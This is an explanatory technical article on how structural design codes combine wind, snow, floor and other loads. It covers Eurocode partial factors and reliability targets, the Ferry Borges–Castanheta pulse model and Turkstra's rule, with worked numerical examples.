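# Load combination rules: how structural codes allow for the improbability of simultaneous extreme loads

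## Loads, design values and reliability targets

Load combination rules specify how much of each load structural engineers should assume acts on a building or bridge at the same time. Wind, snow, traffic and crowd loads vary over time and seldom reach their extremes together. Design codes therefore allow engineers to take one of these loads at its extreme value and the others at reduced values. In Europe these codes are the Eurocodes, and the first of them, EN 1990, contains the rules on loads and safety that all the others share.

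A beam in the frame of an office building carries its own weight, the weight of the floor slab above it, and the people and furniture on the slab. The frame also keeps the building from swaying, so wind bends the beam a little further. Suppose that, where the bending is worst, the weight of the beam and slab contributes 100 kilonewton-metres (kNm, the unit of bending), a very full floor contributes 60 and a severe storm 40. The engineer must decide what total to design the beam for.

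The simplest answer is 200 kNm, the sum of all three. This method, called full addition, does not require the engineer to know how the loads vary over time. However, it assumes that the fullest floor and the worst storm occur at the same moment, and the owner pays for the extra steel and concrete this requires throughout the building. Leaving out the wind would give 160 kNm, which is too low because people also work in the office on windy days. The right figure lies between the two and depends on what counts as a "severe" load and how rare a failure should be.

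### Permanent and variable loads

The Eurocodes use the word "action" for anything that stresses a structure, including temperature changes and uneven ground settlement; this section uses "load". BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of EN 1990, classifies loads by how they change over time. A permanent load, such as the weight of a beam or slab, acts throughout the period of interest and either hardly varies in size or changes in one direction until it reaches a limit. Variable loads rise and fall, and include wind, snow and the weight of people on a floor. Explosions and vehicle impacts are classed separately as accidental loads and have their own rules.

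Any statement about how large a variable load may become must specify a span of time, called the reference period. A wind speed with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year has a 64% chance of being exceeded at least once during a building's 50-year life, if the years are independent.

For a single variable load, the largest value in the reference period is usually the one that matters, according to *Reliability Analysis Principles*, an annex to the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS). The value at an arbitrary moment, called the point-in-time value, seldom matters. With two variable loads, the point-in-time value matters too, because when the wind peaks, the floor carries whatever load happens to be on it at that moment. Turkstra's rule, an approximation much used in code writing, adds the peak wind load to this point-in-time floor load.

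Engineers start from a "severe" load called the characteristic value. For wind, snow and other climatic loads, EN 1990 sets it at the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in a year. The average time between exceedances, called the mean return period, is then 50 years. Exceedances occur irregularly, so two may come in one decade, and there is a 36% chance that none comes in 50 years. A building with a 50-year life will therefore more likely than not experience a load above the characteristic value.

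The characteristic value of a permanent load is normally its mean, because the weight of a building varies so little. BSI allows this where the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is small, and gives 5 to 10% as the usual range. If the statistical distribution of a variable load is unknown, the code writers may set a nominal value.

These definitions suggest that adding characteristic loads in full is overly conservative. If wind and snow were independent, the chance that both exceeded their characteristic values in the same year would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. Even in such a year, the two extremes might occur months apart.

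### Design values and limit states

Engineers describe each kind of failure that a design must prevent by a limit state, the boundary beyond which the structure no longer does what it should. Ultimate limit states concern collapse and the safety of people, while serviceability limit states concern problems such as sagging floors, unpleasant vibration and cracked partitions. The combination rules discussed here apply mostly to ultimate limit states.

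To check an ultimate limit state, the engineer multiplies each characteristic load by a partial factor to get its design value. The partial factor allows for the load being worse than its characteristic value and for errors in the model that converts loads into stresses. For ordinary building members, BSI recommends 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable loads. Loads that help the structure get lower factors. A permanent load that holds a roof down against the wind gets 1.00, and a variable load that helps gets zero because it may be absent when needed.

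For material strength, the engineer usually starts from a low value that only 5% of samples would fall below, and divides it by a partial factor for the material. The design passes if the combined effect of the design loads does not exceed the design resistance.

For the office beam, the permanent load contributes a design moment of 1.35 × 100 = 135 kNm, the people 1.50 × 60 = 90 kNm and the wind 1.50 × 40 = 60 kNm. Adding all three gives 285 kNm, and leaving out the wind gives 225 kNm. The partial factors have widened the gap between these totals from 40 to 60 kNm, so the choice of combination rule now has a larger effect on the design moment.

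Under EN 1990, engineers need not combine loads that cannot physically occur together, such as deep snow and the highest summer temperature. Where loads can occur together, the engineer picks one variable load as the leading load and takes it at its full design value. The engineer then multiplies each of the other variable loads, called accompanying loads, by a combination factor that is normally below 1.

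BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) is newer than the 2002 text and belongs to a second generation of Eurocodes, which keeps the limit states and partial factors. In the United Kingdom, though, the first generation normally remains the applicable standard until BSI withdraws it on 30 March 2028.

### The reliability index

BSI explains that most of the partial factors come from calibration to long experience of building, not from a probability calculation. The code writers chose values that reproduce designs known to stand up, and they also checked the results against a probability of failure. A combination rule needs such a check because it removes some safety margin on the ground that the margin is unlikely to be needed.

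Let R be the resistance of the beam and E the effect of the loads on it, both uncertain. The beam survives as long as the safety margin

g = R − E

stays above zero. If g follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the failure probability depends only on how many standard deviations lie between the mean of g and zero. That number is the reliability index, written β:

β = (mean of g) / (standard deviation of g)

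The failure probability is then P = Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For other distributions, engineers calculate the failure probability first and then convert it to the β that would give the same probability under a normal distribution. Raising β from 3.09 to 4.27 lowers the failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

For ordinary buildings, EN 1990 sets a target reliability index of β = 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target applies to a single structural member, such as a beam or column, and is higher when the consequences of failure are more serious and lower when they are less so.

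| Reliability class | Examples | β over 50 years | Failures per 100,000 members in 50 years | β over 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Greenhouses, storage buildings | 3.3 | about 48 | 4.2 |
| RC2 | Homes, offices | 3.8 | about 7 | 4.7 |
| RC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | about 0.9 | 5.2 |

The one-year targets are nearly equivalent to the fifty-year targets, although their β values are higher. A β of 4.7 means a failure probability of 1.3 in a million per year, or about 6.5 in 100,000 over fifty years. According to BSI, this conversion is valid only when the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maxima are independent. Wind loads meet this condition, but the strength of a steel beam does not vary independently from year to year. A beam made of weak steel is weak in all fifty years, so the risk no longer grows in proportion to time.

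BSI describes these probabilities as notional values, useful for comparing designs and calibrating codes. They do not predict how often structures will collapse, because real failure rates depend heavily on human error, which the partial factors leave out. The calculated probabilities also depend on the assumed shape of the distributions' tails, where there is little data. For simplicity, EN 1990 used normal distributions for variable loads when setting its targets, but it notes that extreme value distributions would suit them better.

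### Sensitivity factors

A target for β sets the total distance between load and resistance, but an engineer checking a beam needs a separate design value for each. Sensitivity factors split that distance between the two.

Suppose the largest total bending moment on the office beam in 50 years has a mean of 150 kNm and a standard deviation of 30 kNm, and the beam's resistance has a mean of 340 kNm and a standard deviation of 40 kNm. If both are normal and independent, the margin between them has a mean of 190 kNm and a standard deviation of √(40² + 30²) = 50 kNm. This is less than the sum of the two standard deviations, 70 kNm, because a weak beam and a heavy load seldom coincide. β is therefore 190/50 = 3.8, which equals the target.

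The sensitivity factor of each side is its standard deviation divided by that of the margin, which gives 40/50 = 0.8 for resistance and 30/50 = 0.6 for load. The design resistance is therefore 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below its mean, and the design load is 0.6 × 3.8 = 2.28 standard deviations above its mean. Both are about 218 kNm. This is the design point, the most likely combination of load and resistance at which the beam fails.

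Setting the design values of both load and strength the full 3.8 standard deviations from their means would raise the beam's required mean resistance from 340 to 416 kNm, about 22%, and β would be 5.3. This is full addition applied to a load and a strength instead of to two loads, and it overshoots for the same reason.

Since the standard deviations differ from one structure to the next, BSI offers fixed factors of 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for load effects (written −0.7, where the sign shows only the direction). The squares of exact factors add up to 1, whereas 0.8² + 0.7² is 1.13, so the fixed pair is usually conservative. For the office beam, it would require a mean resistance of 351 kNm and give β ≈ 4.0. This extra margin disappears when either the load effect or the resistance is much more uncertain than the other. EN 1990 permits the fixed pair as long as the standard deviation of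 the load effect is between 0.16 and 7.6 times that of the resistance. At the upper limit, the same calculation gives a β of only about 3.0. Outside the range, the factor is 1.0 for the more uncertain of the two and 0.4 for the other.

The factor of 0.7 also shows how far a design load should lie beyond a characteristic one. With β = 3.8, the 50-year maximum of a leading variable load should exceed its design value with probability Φ(−0.7 × 3.8), or about 0.4%. If the yearly maxima are independent, the design value has a return period of nearly 13,000 years, compared with 50 years for the characteristic value.

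### How close the factors come to the target

Whether a factor of 1.50 covers that distance depends on the load. Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for the standard, still treats 3.8 as the central reference value for the second generation in his presentation *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (2025). His assessment of the partial factors comes from Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, who conclude in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* that designs with 1.35 and 1.50 reach the target on average and with sufficient accuracy. The factors they found to fit the target best were 1.20 for permanent loads, 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow.

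The change would matter little for a heavy concrete building, because the lower factor on the weight would offset much of the increase on the other loads. But for a light roof where snow causes four times the moment that the weight does, say 80 kNm against 20, the total design moment would rise from 147 to 212 kNm, an increase of 44%. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues advised caution. They thought the theoretical basis was open to question, saw no urgent need for the change given the track record of existing structures, and pointed to the possible economic consequences. The committee kept the factors of 1.35 and 1.50.

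Designs with an average β of 3.8 can still differ widely in reliability. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* covered a large portfolio of design situations and found that the average β generally exceeds the target, but the scatter is wide and a non-negligible share of designs falls short. Each country may set its own partial factors, which adds to the spread. JRC, the European Commission's research service, calculated β for members designed with the factors that different countries had chosen. For a typical ratio of loads, β ranged from 2.9 (about 2 failures in 1,000) for a composite steel and concrete slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. JRC still judged the general level good, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members. A reduction for loads that seldom coincide may make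 no noticeable difference to the safety of the masonry wall, but the slab has much less margin.

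## Loads as pulses in time: the Ferry Borges–Castanheta model

How far a code can safely reduce an accompanying load depends on how often that load is high when the leading load peaks. The distribution of each load's 50-year maximum describes how high the load gets, but not when it peaks or how long it stays high. Engineers therefore need a model of how each load changes over time.

Two Portuguese engineers, J. Ferry Borges and M. Castanheta, developed one of the simplest such models in Lisbon. The second volume of their course, *Structural Safety* (1971), from the International Federation for Structural Concrete (fib), ends its part on load combinations with simplified rules for design codes. In *Structural Reliability Methods*, Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) concede that the model is too idealised to reflect a load's history in realistic detail. They use it anyway because it captures the main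 effect of random load changes on the failure probability and is easy to describe in a code.

### Trains of pulses

The model replaces the real history of a load with a train of rectangular pulses. The load keeps one value for a fixed time, called the basic period, and then jumps to a new value for the next. Each value is drawn independently from the distribution of the load's point-in-time value.

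The repetition number is the number of basic periods in the reference period. The lecture note *Load combinations* (Sørensen, 2004) gives wind a basic period of one day, and therefore a repetition number of 360 in a year of twelve 30-day months. It gives the load on a floor a basic period of half a year and a repetition number of 2.

When several loads act together, the model requires each basic period to be a whole-number multiple of the next shorter one. For example, a year can be treated as 52 weeks. A slow load then stays constant while a faster one goes through a whole number of pulses. The loads must also be independent, so the model in this form does not cover loads that tend to rise together.

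### The largest sum of two loads

Let A be the slower load and B the faster one. The reference period contains n basic periods of A, each of which contains m basic periods of B. F_A(x) and F_B(x) are the probabilities that a single pulse of A and of B, respectively, is at most x.

The calculation starts with a single period of A. During that period B takes m independent values, and the largest of them is at most x only if all m are. The probability of this is

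F_B(x)^m

Since A does not change during the period, the largest total is A plus the largest value of B. If A equals x, the total stays at or below z when the largest B is at most z − x. Averaging over the possible values of A gives

G(z) = ∫ F_B(z − x)^m f_A(x) dx

where f_A is the probability density of A. Mathematicians call this kind of integral a convolution. G(z) is the probability that the total does not exceed z at any time during one period of A.

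The n periods of A are independent of each other, so the probability that the total stays at or below z throughout the reference period is

G(z)^n

This result is exact within the model. Full addition instead sums the largest A from all n periods and the largest B from all n × m pulses, even if they occurred decades apart.

The formula holds when the effects of the loads add up and act in the same direction, as when a crowd and a storm bend the office beam the same way. If one load relieved the other, the largest total would occur when the relieving load was small, so using that load's maximum would be wrong.

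### A worked example

Suppose load A gets a new value every year and is high with probability 0.02, while load B gets a new value every week and is high with probability 0.001. The reference period is 50 years, so n = 50 and m = 52. Load A contributes 20 kNm to a beam's bending moment in an ordinary year and 60 kNm when it is high. Load B contributes 10 kNm in an ordinary week and 40 kNm when it is high.

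Each load is likely to be high at some point in the 50 years. The chance is 1 − 0.98^50 = 63.6% for A and, over 2,600 weeks, 1 − 0.999^2600 = 92.6% for B. The chance that both loads are high at some point, though not necessarily at the same time, is 0.636 × 0.926, or about 59%.

To find out how often they are high together, the calculation begins with one year. The chance that B is high in at least one of the 52 weeks is 1 − 0.999^52 = 5.07%. The chance that this happens in a year when A is also high is 0.02 × 0.0507, or about 1 in 1,000. Over 50 years this gives

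1 − (1 − 0.001014)^50 = 4.9%

Both loads are thus more likely than not to reach their high values during the building's life, but the chance that they do so in the same week is only about 1 in 20.

The same steps give the full distribution of the largest total. Because A has only two possible values, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. The total stays at 30 kNm for a whole year if A is low and B is low every week, which has probability 0.98 × 0.9493 = 0.930. It stays at or below 60 kNm if A is low, which has probability 0.98. It stays at or below 70 kNm unless both loads are high at once. Raising these probabilities to the power of 50 gives the last column of the table.

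| Largest total | Condition | Chance in one year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 kNm | A or B is high | 7.0% | 97.3% |
| At least 70 kNm | A is high | 2.0% | 63.6% |
| 100 kNm | A and B are high in the same week | 0.10% | 4.9% |

Full addition would put the chance of reaching 100 kNm at 59%, about twelve times too high. Even so, 70 kNm is not a safe design value. The Eurocode sensitivity factors imply that a leading load should have only about a 0.4% chance of exceeding its design value in 50 years, and 4.9% is far above that. An engineer working to that standard would still have to design this beam for 100 kNm.

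The example allows no intermediate design value because each load has only two possible values. Real loads take a continuous range of values, and the combined load exceeded with a probability of 0.4% is normally less than the sum of the two separate design values. The difference depends on the loads' distributions and basic periods.

### Why duration matters

The high value of A in the example occurs once in 50 years on average and lasts a year. It could occur just as often but last only a week, like a short spell of heavy snow. The table below varies the basic period of A and adjusts the probability of a high value in each period to keep the average at one high period in 50 years. Load B stays the same.

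| Basic period of A | Chance that A is high in one period | Both high at some time in 50 years | High together in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.2 | 62% | 34% |
| 1 year | 0.02 | 59% | 4.9% |
| 13 weeks | 0.005 | 59% | 1.3% |
| 1 week | 0.00038 | 59% | 0.1% |

The chance that the two high values occur at the same time varies by a factor of more than 300 across the four cases, but the third column hardly changes. An engineer who looked only at how rare the two values are would therefore treat the cases alike.

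When both high values are rare, an approximation shows why. A high period of A opens a window for B, and the longer the window, the more likely B is to be high at some time within it. The chance of a meeting is therefore roughly

(reference period) × (high periods of A per year) × (high periods of B per year) × (basic period of A in years)

For the original example, this gives 50 × 0.02 × 0.052 × 1 = 5.2%, close to the exact 4.9%. With a ten-year basic period, the approximation is too crude because B may well be high more than once in the same window.

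The longer of the two durations has much more effect on the chance of a meeting, so the basic period of B does not appear in the approximation. If B changed only once a year and were high with probability 0.052, to give as many high periods as before, the chance of a meeting would be 5.1% instead of 4.9%.

The ten-year case is plausible. Engineers often split the load on a floor into a sustained part, such as furniture and the people usually present, and an extraordinary part, such as a crowded party. In the examples in *Time-variant global reliability of concrete structures under multihazards* (Li and Chen, 2024), the sustained part changes once every ten years on average. If a tenant fills an office with heavy filing cabinets, the storms of the next several years will all hit while the floor is heavily loaded.

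Even when an engineer knows what share of the time a load is high, the length of each pulse still matters. Load B is high for 0.1% of the time. If it kept that share but changed daily instead of weekly, the chance of it coinciding with a high A at least once in 50 years would rise from 4.9% to 26%. Both loads would still be high together for an expected total of about nine hours in 50 years, but those hours would be split into more and shorter episodes, making at least one episode more likely. The number of episodes matters, rather than their total length, for a beam that fails the first time the total load exceeds its resistance.

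### Three or more loads

Adding a third, faster load C requires no new mathematics. During one pulse of B, the largest value of C is added to B. The result is a new load that changes as often as B and whose values are again independent, so it is itself a pulse train. The engineer then combines it with A as before. If there are k pulses of C in each pulse of B, the two steps are

H(z) = ∫ F_C(z − x)^k f_B(x) dx

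G(z) = ∫ H(z − x)^m f_A(x) dx

and the answer for the reference period is again G(z)^n. Ditlevsen and Madsen show that this reduction works for any number of loads, each additional load costing one more convolution.

Suppose C changes daily and is high on 1% of days. It is high at least once in a given week with probability 1 − 0.99^7 = 6.8%, so B and C are high together in that week with probability 0.000068. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is 0.35%. For all three loads to be high at once, A must also be high in that year, and the chance of this happening in 50 years is about 0.35%. C is almost certain to be high at some time in 50 years, so the chance that all three loads are high at some time, but not necessarily together, is still 59%. Adding the loads at their full values therefore becomes more wasteful as the number of loads grows.

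For continuous distributions, the convolutions seldom have exact formulas, so engineers often use an approximation called the Rackwitz–Fiessler algorithm. For two loads, it starts with a trial pair of values that add up to the total of interest. It replaces each load's distribution with a normal distribution that has the same cumulative probability and the same density at the trial value. Normal distributions are easy to add, so the algorithm can then calculate which pair of values is most likely to produce the total. That pair becomes the next trial, and the calculation repeats until the pair stops changing.

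Ditlevsen and Madsen apply the model to a column in a multi-storey house. The column carries a permanent load, extraordinary loads on the six floors above it, and snow. The floor loads change 400 times a year, and snow takes five independent values each winter, which lasts half the year. The calculation adds each snow value to the largest of the 40 successive six-floor totals that occur during that snow pulse. It then adds the permanent load to the largest of these five sums or the largest floor total of the summer, whichever is greater.

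For one level of total load, simulation gave a 0.936 probability that the load would stay below that level for a year, and the algorithm gave 0.938. The difference was well within the simulation's error, though the algorithm needed some simulation for its first step. The algorithm was less accurate for the density at that level, giving about twice the simulated value. An engineer who needs only the probability can accept that error, but the density determines how quickly the probability changes with the load.

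### Independence between pulses

Real loads are correlated from one basic period to the next. A windy day is often followed by another, and a crowded office tends to stay crowded. *Time-Variant Reliability*, a set of lecture notes from Aalborg University, describes this for loads that fluctuate at nearly a single frequency. Such a load's crossings of a low or medium level tend to come in clumps. At a very high level, usually only the highest peak of each clump exceeds the level, and the crossings become nearly independent.

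The independence assumption should work fairly well for the leading load because that load is at an extreme level. Clumping matters more for the accompanying load, which is usually at a more ordinary level.

Whether clumping makes the model unsafe depends on the data the engineer starts from. Suppose the engineer knows how often B is high in a single week, but the high weeks come in pairs. A year then has 26 independent draws instead of 52, and the chance that A and B are high together in 50 years falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. The model that assumes independent weeks therefore overestimates this chance by a factor of about two, which is conservative.

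Often, though, the engineer has only the distribution of yearly maxima and must invert the power formula. If a year contains m independent pulses, the distribution of one pulse is the m-th root of the yearly distribution. An engineer who assumes more independent pulses than really occur will underestimate both the ordinary load and the accompanying load.

Sørensen's example with snow and wind takes the 24th root of the yearly wind distribution to describe the largest wind load in 15 days. The yearly maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, a common model for extremes, with a standard deviation of 40% of its mean. The resulting 15-day maximum averages only about 1% of the mean yearly maximum and is negative in more than half of the periods. This wind load cannot be negative, so the formula is being used outside the range where the Gumbel distribution fits. Engineers should estimate everyday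 wind loads from records of ordinary days instead.

### Constant height

Wind also changes a great deal within a day, but the model keeps each pulse at one height. If the engineer sets the pulse to the day's average wind, the model leaves out the gusts. Setting it to the strongest gust makes that gust last all day and coincide with the peak of every faster-varying load that day, so a gust at three in the morning is combined with the afternoon's crowd.

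JCSS's *General Principles* describes a common remedy, which is to model wind in two layers. Pulses represent the long-term average, and a continuous random process added to them represents the gusts. The engineer calculates how often the gusts push the total over the limit for given values of the slow layer, then averages over the possible slow values. This makes the calculation more complicated, because the gust layer no longer fits the simple power formula.

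Madsen reviewed the proposed load models in *Load Models and Load Combinations* and concluded that pulse processes, together with Gaussian processes (continuous processes whose values follow normal distributions), describe the slow variation of most building loads well.

### Fixed length

Nobody replaces office furniture at exact intervals, and weather systems do not last a whole number of days. A more flexible model lets the load jump at random times. In its simplest version, a Poisson process, jumps occur at a constant average rate λ regardless of when the last one happened. The probability that a single load stays at or below x during a time T is then

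F(x) × exp(−λT × (1 − F(x)))

whereas the pulse model gives F(x) raised to the power λT. For load A, with one jump a year on average, the random version puts the chance of at least one high value in 50 years at 63.9%. The fixed version gave 63.6%, so for one load the difference is negligible.

With two loads, random lengths also remove the nesting, so a pulse of B may straddle two pulses of A. A high week of B can then overlap a high pulse of A that begins halfway through that week. The expected number of times that the two loads become high together gives an upper bound of 5.3% for the example, compared with 4.9% for fixed lengths. The nesting requirement therefore introduces little error here, because a week is much shorter than a year. It could matter more if the two loads had similar basic periods that were not multiples of each other. Li and Chen let loads arrive at random times and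 found that the pulse model's probabilities were within 1% of simulation in some cases and about 17% off in others.

### Loads that are absent part of the time

Snow, crowds and strong winds are often not there at all. The model can include this by giving each pulse a probability p of being zero. The distribution of the load for x ≥ 0 becomes

F(x) = p + (1 − p) × F*(x)

where F* is the distribution when the load is present. Taking the maximum over m pulses reduces the chance of zero to p^m. If a load is absent in 90% of weeks, the chance that it is absent for the whole year is only 0.4%.

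The jump at zero complicates the use of the Rackwitz–Fiessler algorithm, which needs smooth distributions. Ditlevsen and Madsen avoid the jump by using a normal variable and counting every negative value as zero load. In their column example, the chosen mean and standard deviation make snow absent in about two-thirds of the winter periods and leave each floor free of extraordinary load about 98% of the time.

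Seasons are harder to handle because the model assumes the distribution of a load is the same all year. When snow is the leading or accompanying load, Sørensen counts only the 150 days from November to March and uses only the wind on those days. Ditlevsen and Madsen calculate winter and summer separately and take the larger result.

The choice can matter as much as the basic period. Suppose load A is snow that lies for 22 weeks of the year, and load B is equally likely to be high in any week. Only the high weeks of B that fall in winter can coincide with the snow, so the chance that both loads are high together in 50 years drops from 4.9% to 2.2%. But if the high weeks of B are caused by winter storms, and there are as many each year as before, the chance is 4.9% again. An engineer who counts the summer weeks as safe must therefore check that the two loads do not share a season.

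## Turkstra's rule and its accuracy

The pulse model gives the whole distribution of the largest total load, but the engineer must know the basic period of every load, and each extra load requires another convolution. Carl Turkstra proposed a simpler rule in 1970. It needs only two distributions for each variable load, one for its maximum over the reference period and one for its point-in-time value.

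The rule assumes that the largest total occurs when one of the variable loads is at its maximum. The engineer takes each variable load in turn as the leading load, adds the point-in-time values of the others, and keeps the worst case. For n variable loads, let M_k be the maximum of load k over the reference period and X_j the point-in-time value of load j. The total with load k leading is

Z_k = M_k + (the sum of X_j over all loads j other than k)

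and the estimate of the largest total is

Z = max(Z_1, Z_2, …, Z_n)

Suppose that people and furniture produce a bending moment in the office beam of 55 kNm at their 50-year maximum and 20 kNm on an ordinary day, and that wind produces 35 kNm at its maximum and 2 kNm on an ordinary day. The maximum floor load plus the ordinary wind gives 57 kNm, and the maximum wind plus the ordinary floor load gives 55 kNm. The engineer uses the larger total, 57 kNm, whereas adding the two maxima would give 90 kNm. In a real calculation all four values are probability distributions, but they are combined in the same way.

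The true largest total depends on how quickly each load changes and how long it stays high, but time does not appear in Z_k. Because the maximum M_k and each X_j are single random variables, the engineer can find the failure probability of each combination from the margin g = R − E, as for a load that never changes.

The rule replaces one problem that varies in time with n ordinary ones. Permanent loads take only one value during a structure's life, as Caprani and Khan explain in *Determination of load combination factors for code calibration*, so they enter every combination in the same way and do not add to the number of checks.

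### Why the rule can only underestimate

Suppose that the floor load peaks at 60 kNm in year 10, when the wind adds 5 kNm, and that the wind peaks at 40 kNm in year 30, when the floor load is 15 kNm. The totals at these peaks are 65 and 55 kNm, so the rule gives 65 kNm. But in year 20 a storm adds 30 kNm while the floor load is 50 kNm. The largest total is 80 kNm, and it occurs when neither load is at its maximum.

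Turkstra's rule never overestimates the largest total. The beam experiences each of the n totals that the engineer compares, so none of them can exceed the largest total of the whole period. The estimate is correct if the largest total occurs at the peak of one of the loads, and too low otherwise. Pearce and Wen (1983), in *A Method for the Combination of Stochastic Time Varying Load Effects*, therefore conclude that the rule always gives an unconservative result.

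The two-load pulse example shows how large the error can be. Load A is high in 2% of years, load B is high in 0.1% of weeks, and the beam experiences 100 kNm only when both are high. If A leads, the chance that A's 50-year maximum is high is 63.6%, and the chance that B is high at that moment is 0.1%, which gives a 0.06% chance of 100 kNm. If B leads, the chances are 92.6% and 2%, which gives 1.9%. The table also includes the two lower totals.

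| Largest total in 50 years | A leading | B leading | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 kNm | 63.6% | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| At least 70 kNm | 63.6% | 2.0% | 63.6% |
| 100 kNm | 0.06% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Turkstra's rule is exact for a total of 70 kNm, because a high value of A is enough to reach it whatever the value of B. The rule is nearly right for 60 kNm. For 100 kNm, the only total that requires both loads to be high, the worse of the two combinations gives 1.9%, less than half the exact 4.9%.

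The reason is that B has an average of 2.6 high weeks in 50 years, and any of them may fall in a high year of A. The combination with B leading includes only the week of B's maximum. The error therefore depends on how many chances the loads have to be high at the same time. The next table varies how often B is high and keeps everything else the same.

| Average number of high weeks of B in 50 years | Exact chance of 100 kNm | Turkstra's rule |
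|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 2.6 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 26 | 34% | 2.0% |

If B is high only once in 500 years, the reference period almost never contains more than one high week, and the rule is nearly exact. If B is high about every two years, the rule underestimates the chance of overload by a factor of 17. The rule works best when an overload requires at least one load to reach a level that is rare in the reference period. It works badly when two fairly common levels can together overload the beam.

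### A closer variant

A variant of the rule, which Li and Chen attribute to the JCSS and date to 1976, can remove much of this error. It differs from Turkstra's rule only when the slower load leads. The engineer then needs to know the largest value that the faster load reaches during one basic period of the slower load, and adds that instead of the faster load's point-in-time value. Since the slower load stays constant during that period, the beam does experience this total, so the variant still cannot overestimate the maximum.

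In the pulse example, B has a 5.07% chance of being high at some time in a given year. With A leading, the chance of reaching 100 kNm becomes 0.636 × 0.0507, or 3.2%, compared with 1.9% under the original rule. With 26 high weeks of B, the variant gives 26%, much closer to the exact 34% than the 2% from Turkstra's rule. However, the variant again requires the engineer to know the basic period of the slower load and the distribution of the faster load's maximum over that period.

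Designers need a load in kilonewton-metres, however, and the error in a probability does not directly give the error in the load. Suppose that the pulses of both loads follow exponential distributions, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. Load A changes every year and averages 10 kNm, and load B changes every week and averages 5 kNm. The design value is the total with a 0.4% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, the probability that the Eurocode sensitivity factors imply for a leading load.

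| Method | Design value |
|---|---|
| Turkstra's rule | 101 kNm |
| JCSS variant | 120 kNm |
| Pulse model (exact) | 120 kNm |
| Full addition | 161 kNm |

In this example, Turkstra's rule gives a value about 15% too low, and full addition gives one about a third too high. A beam designed for 101 kNm would have a 2.5% chance of a higher load in 50 years, about six times the intended 0.4%. The rule's error is large here because exponential loads vary a great deal. If B varied less, its largest value in a year would be closer to its ordinary value, and using the ordinary value would cause a smaller error.

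### Companion-action formats

A code that applied Turkstra's rule literally would need two characteristic values for every variable load, a maximum and a point-in-time value, and a partial factor for each value. Caprani and Khan point out that this makes four numbers per load, or 12 for three loads, which is clearly undesirable in a practical code.

Most codes therefore use the companion-action format, which gives each load one characteristic value and one partial factor, and reduces the load when it accompanies another. *Efficient Multi-Objective Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Bridge Girder* (2025) gives typical factors for a girder under traffic and temperature loads. The traffic factor is 1.35 when traffic is the leading load and 0.95 when it accompanies another, and the corresponding temperature factors are 1.20 and 0.84. The engineer also checks a combination in which the girder's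 own weight is dominant and both variable loads take their lower factors.

The main alternative is to multiply the sum of all variable loads by a single factor, often called a probability reduction factor. Pearce and Wen give the National Building Code of Canada of the time as an example. Its factor was 1.0 for one variable load, 0.7 for two and 0.6 for three.

This format can leave the smaller load out of the design. If two loads cause design moments of 100 and 40 kNm, 0.7 times their sum is 98 kNm, which is less than the larger moment alone, so the engineer designs for 100 kNm. The smaller load has no effect until its moment exceeds 43% of the larger. A companion-action format with a factor of 0.4 on the accompanying load gives 116 kNm. For two moments of 100 kNm, both formats give 140 kNm, so a single factor that is right for equal loads is too low for unequal ones.

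Turkstra and Madsen (1980), in *Load Combinations in Codified Structural Design*, compared the formats. They reviewed models of how floor, snow, wind and earthquake loads vary in time and tested which were adequate. They then calculated combination factors for each format over a range of influence coefficients, which express how strongly each load affects a given structural member. They concluded that the companion-action format was preferable and proposed design values for it.

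Two years later the American standard for minimum design loads, ANSI A58.1-1982, adopted combinations based on Turkstra's rule. According to Pearce and Wen, the rule explains why the floor load had a factor of only 0.5 when it accompanied wind, which had a factor of 1.3. The standard gave only extreme values for each load, so the floor load needed a factor well below 1 to reduce it to roughly its point-in-time value. The committee applied Turkstra's rule when it set the factors, so designers only had to multiply the loads by them.

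McAllister and Ellingwood, in *Load Combination Requirements in ASCE Standard 7-10*, describe the strength combinations in that American standard as an advance on the 1982 set, which engineers had by then widely accepted. GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* describes the American highway bridge code as essentially an implementation of Turkstra's rule.

GeoPrac justifies the rule by saying that the chance of two or more loads being at their extremes together is negligible. That chance depends on the loads, however, and in the pulse example it is 4.9% in 50 years.

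Alongside the new format, the single-factor approach survived in allowable stress design, an older method in which engineers keep stresses under unfactored loads below a fixed limit. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) describes a traditional one-third increase in the allowable stress, which engineers often apply instead as a factor of 3/4 on the loads. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2014), the 2002 edition of the American standard still allowed a 25% reduction of transient loads in such combinations.

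The single factor of 0.75 was not necessarily less safe than companion action. Pearce and Wen found it conservative for a combination of permanent load, floor load and wind, with occupants changing every eight years on average and ten significant winds a year. The case for companion action is that its errors vary less from one mix of loads to another. A committee that uses Turkstra's rule to choose the accompanying values still has to allow for the rule's tendency to underestimate the combined load.

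### Counting coincidences

Two other methods account for how often loads coincide. Y. K. Wen of the University of Illinois published the load coincidence method in 1977. It models each load as a series of pulses that arrive at random times, with an average rate λ and average duration μ, and distinguishes events in which A acts alone, B acts alone, and both act together.

To find how often the two loads act together, suppose that a pulse of A has begun. It lasts μ_A on average, and pulses of B arrive during that time at the rate λ_B. Pulses of A can likewise arrive while B is already acting. Adding the two possibilities gives the rate of coincidences:

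λ_AB = λ_A × λ_B × (μ_A + μ_B)

Let p_A, p_B and p_AB be the probabilities that the load exceeds the beam's resistance during each kind of event. The probability that the beam survives for a time T is then approximately

exp(−T × (λ_A p_A + λ_B p_B + λ_AB p_AB))

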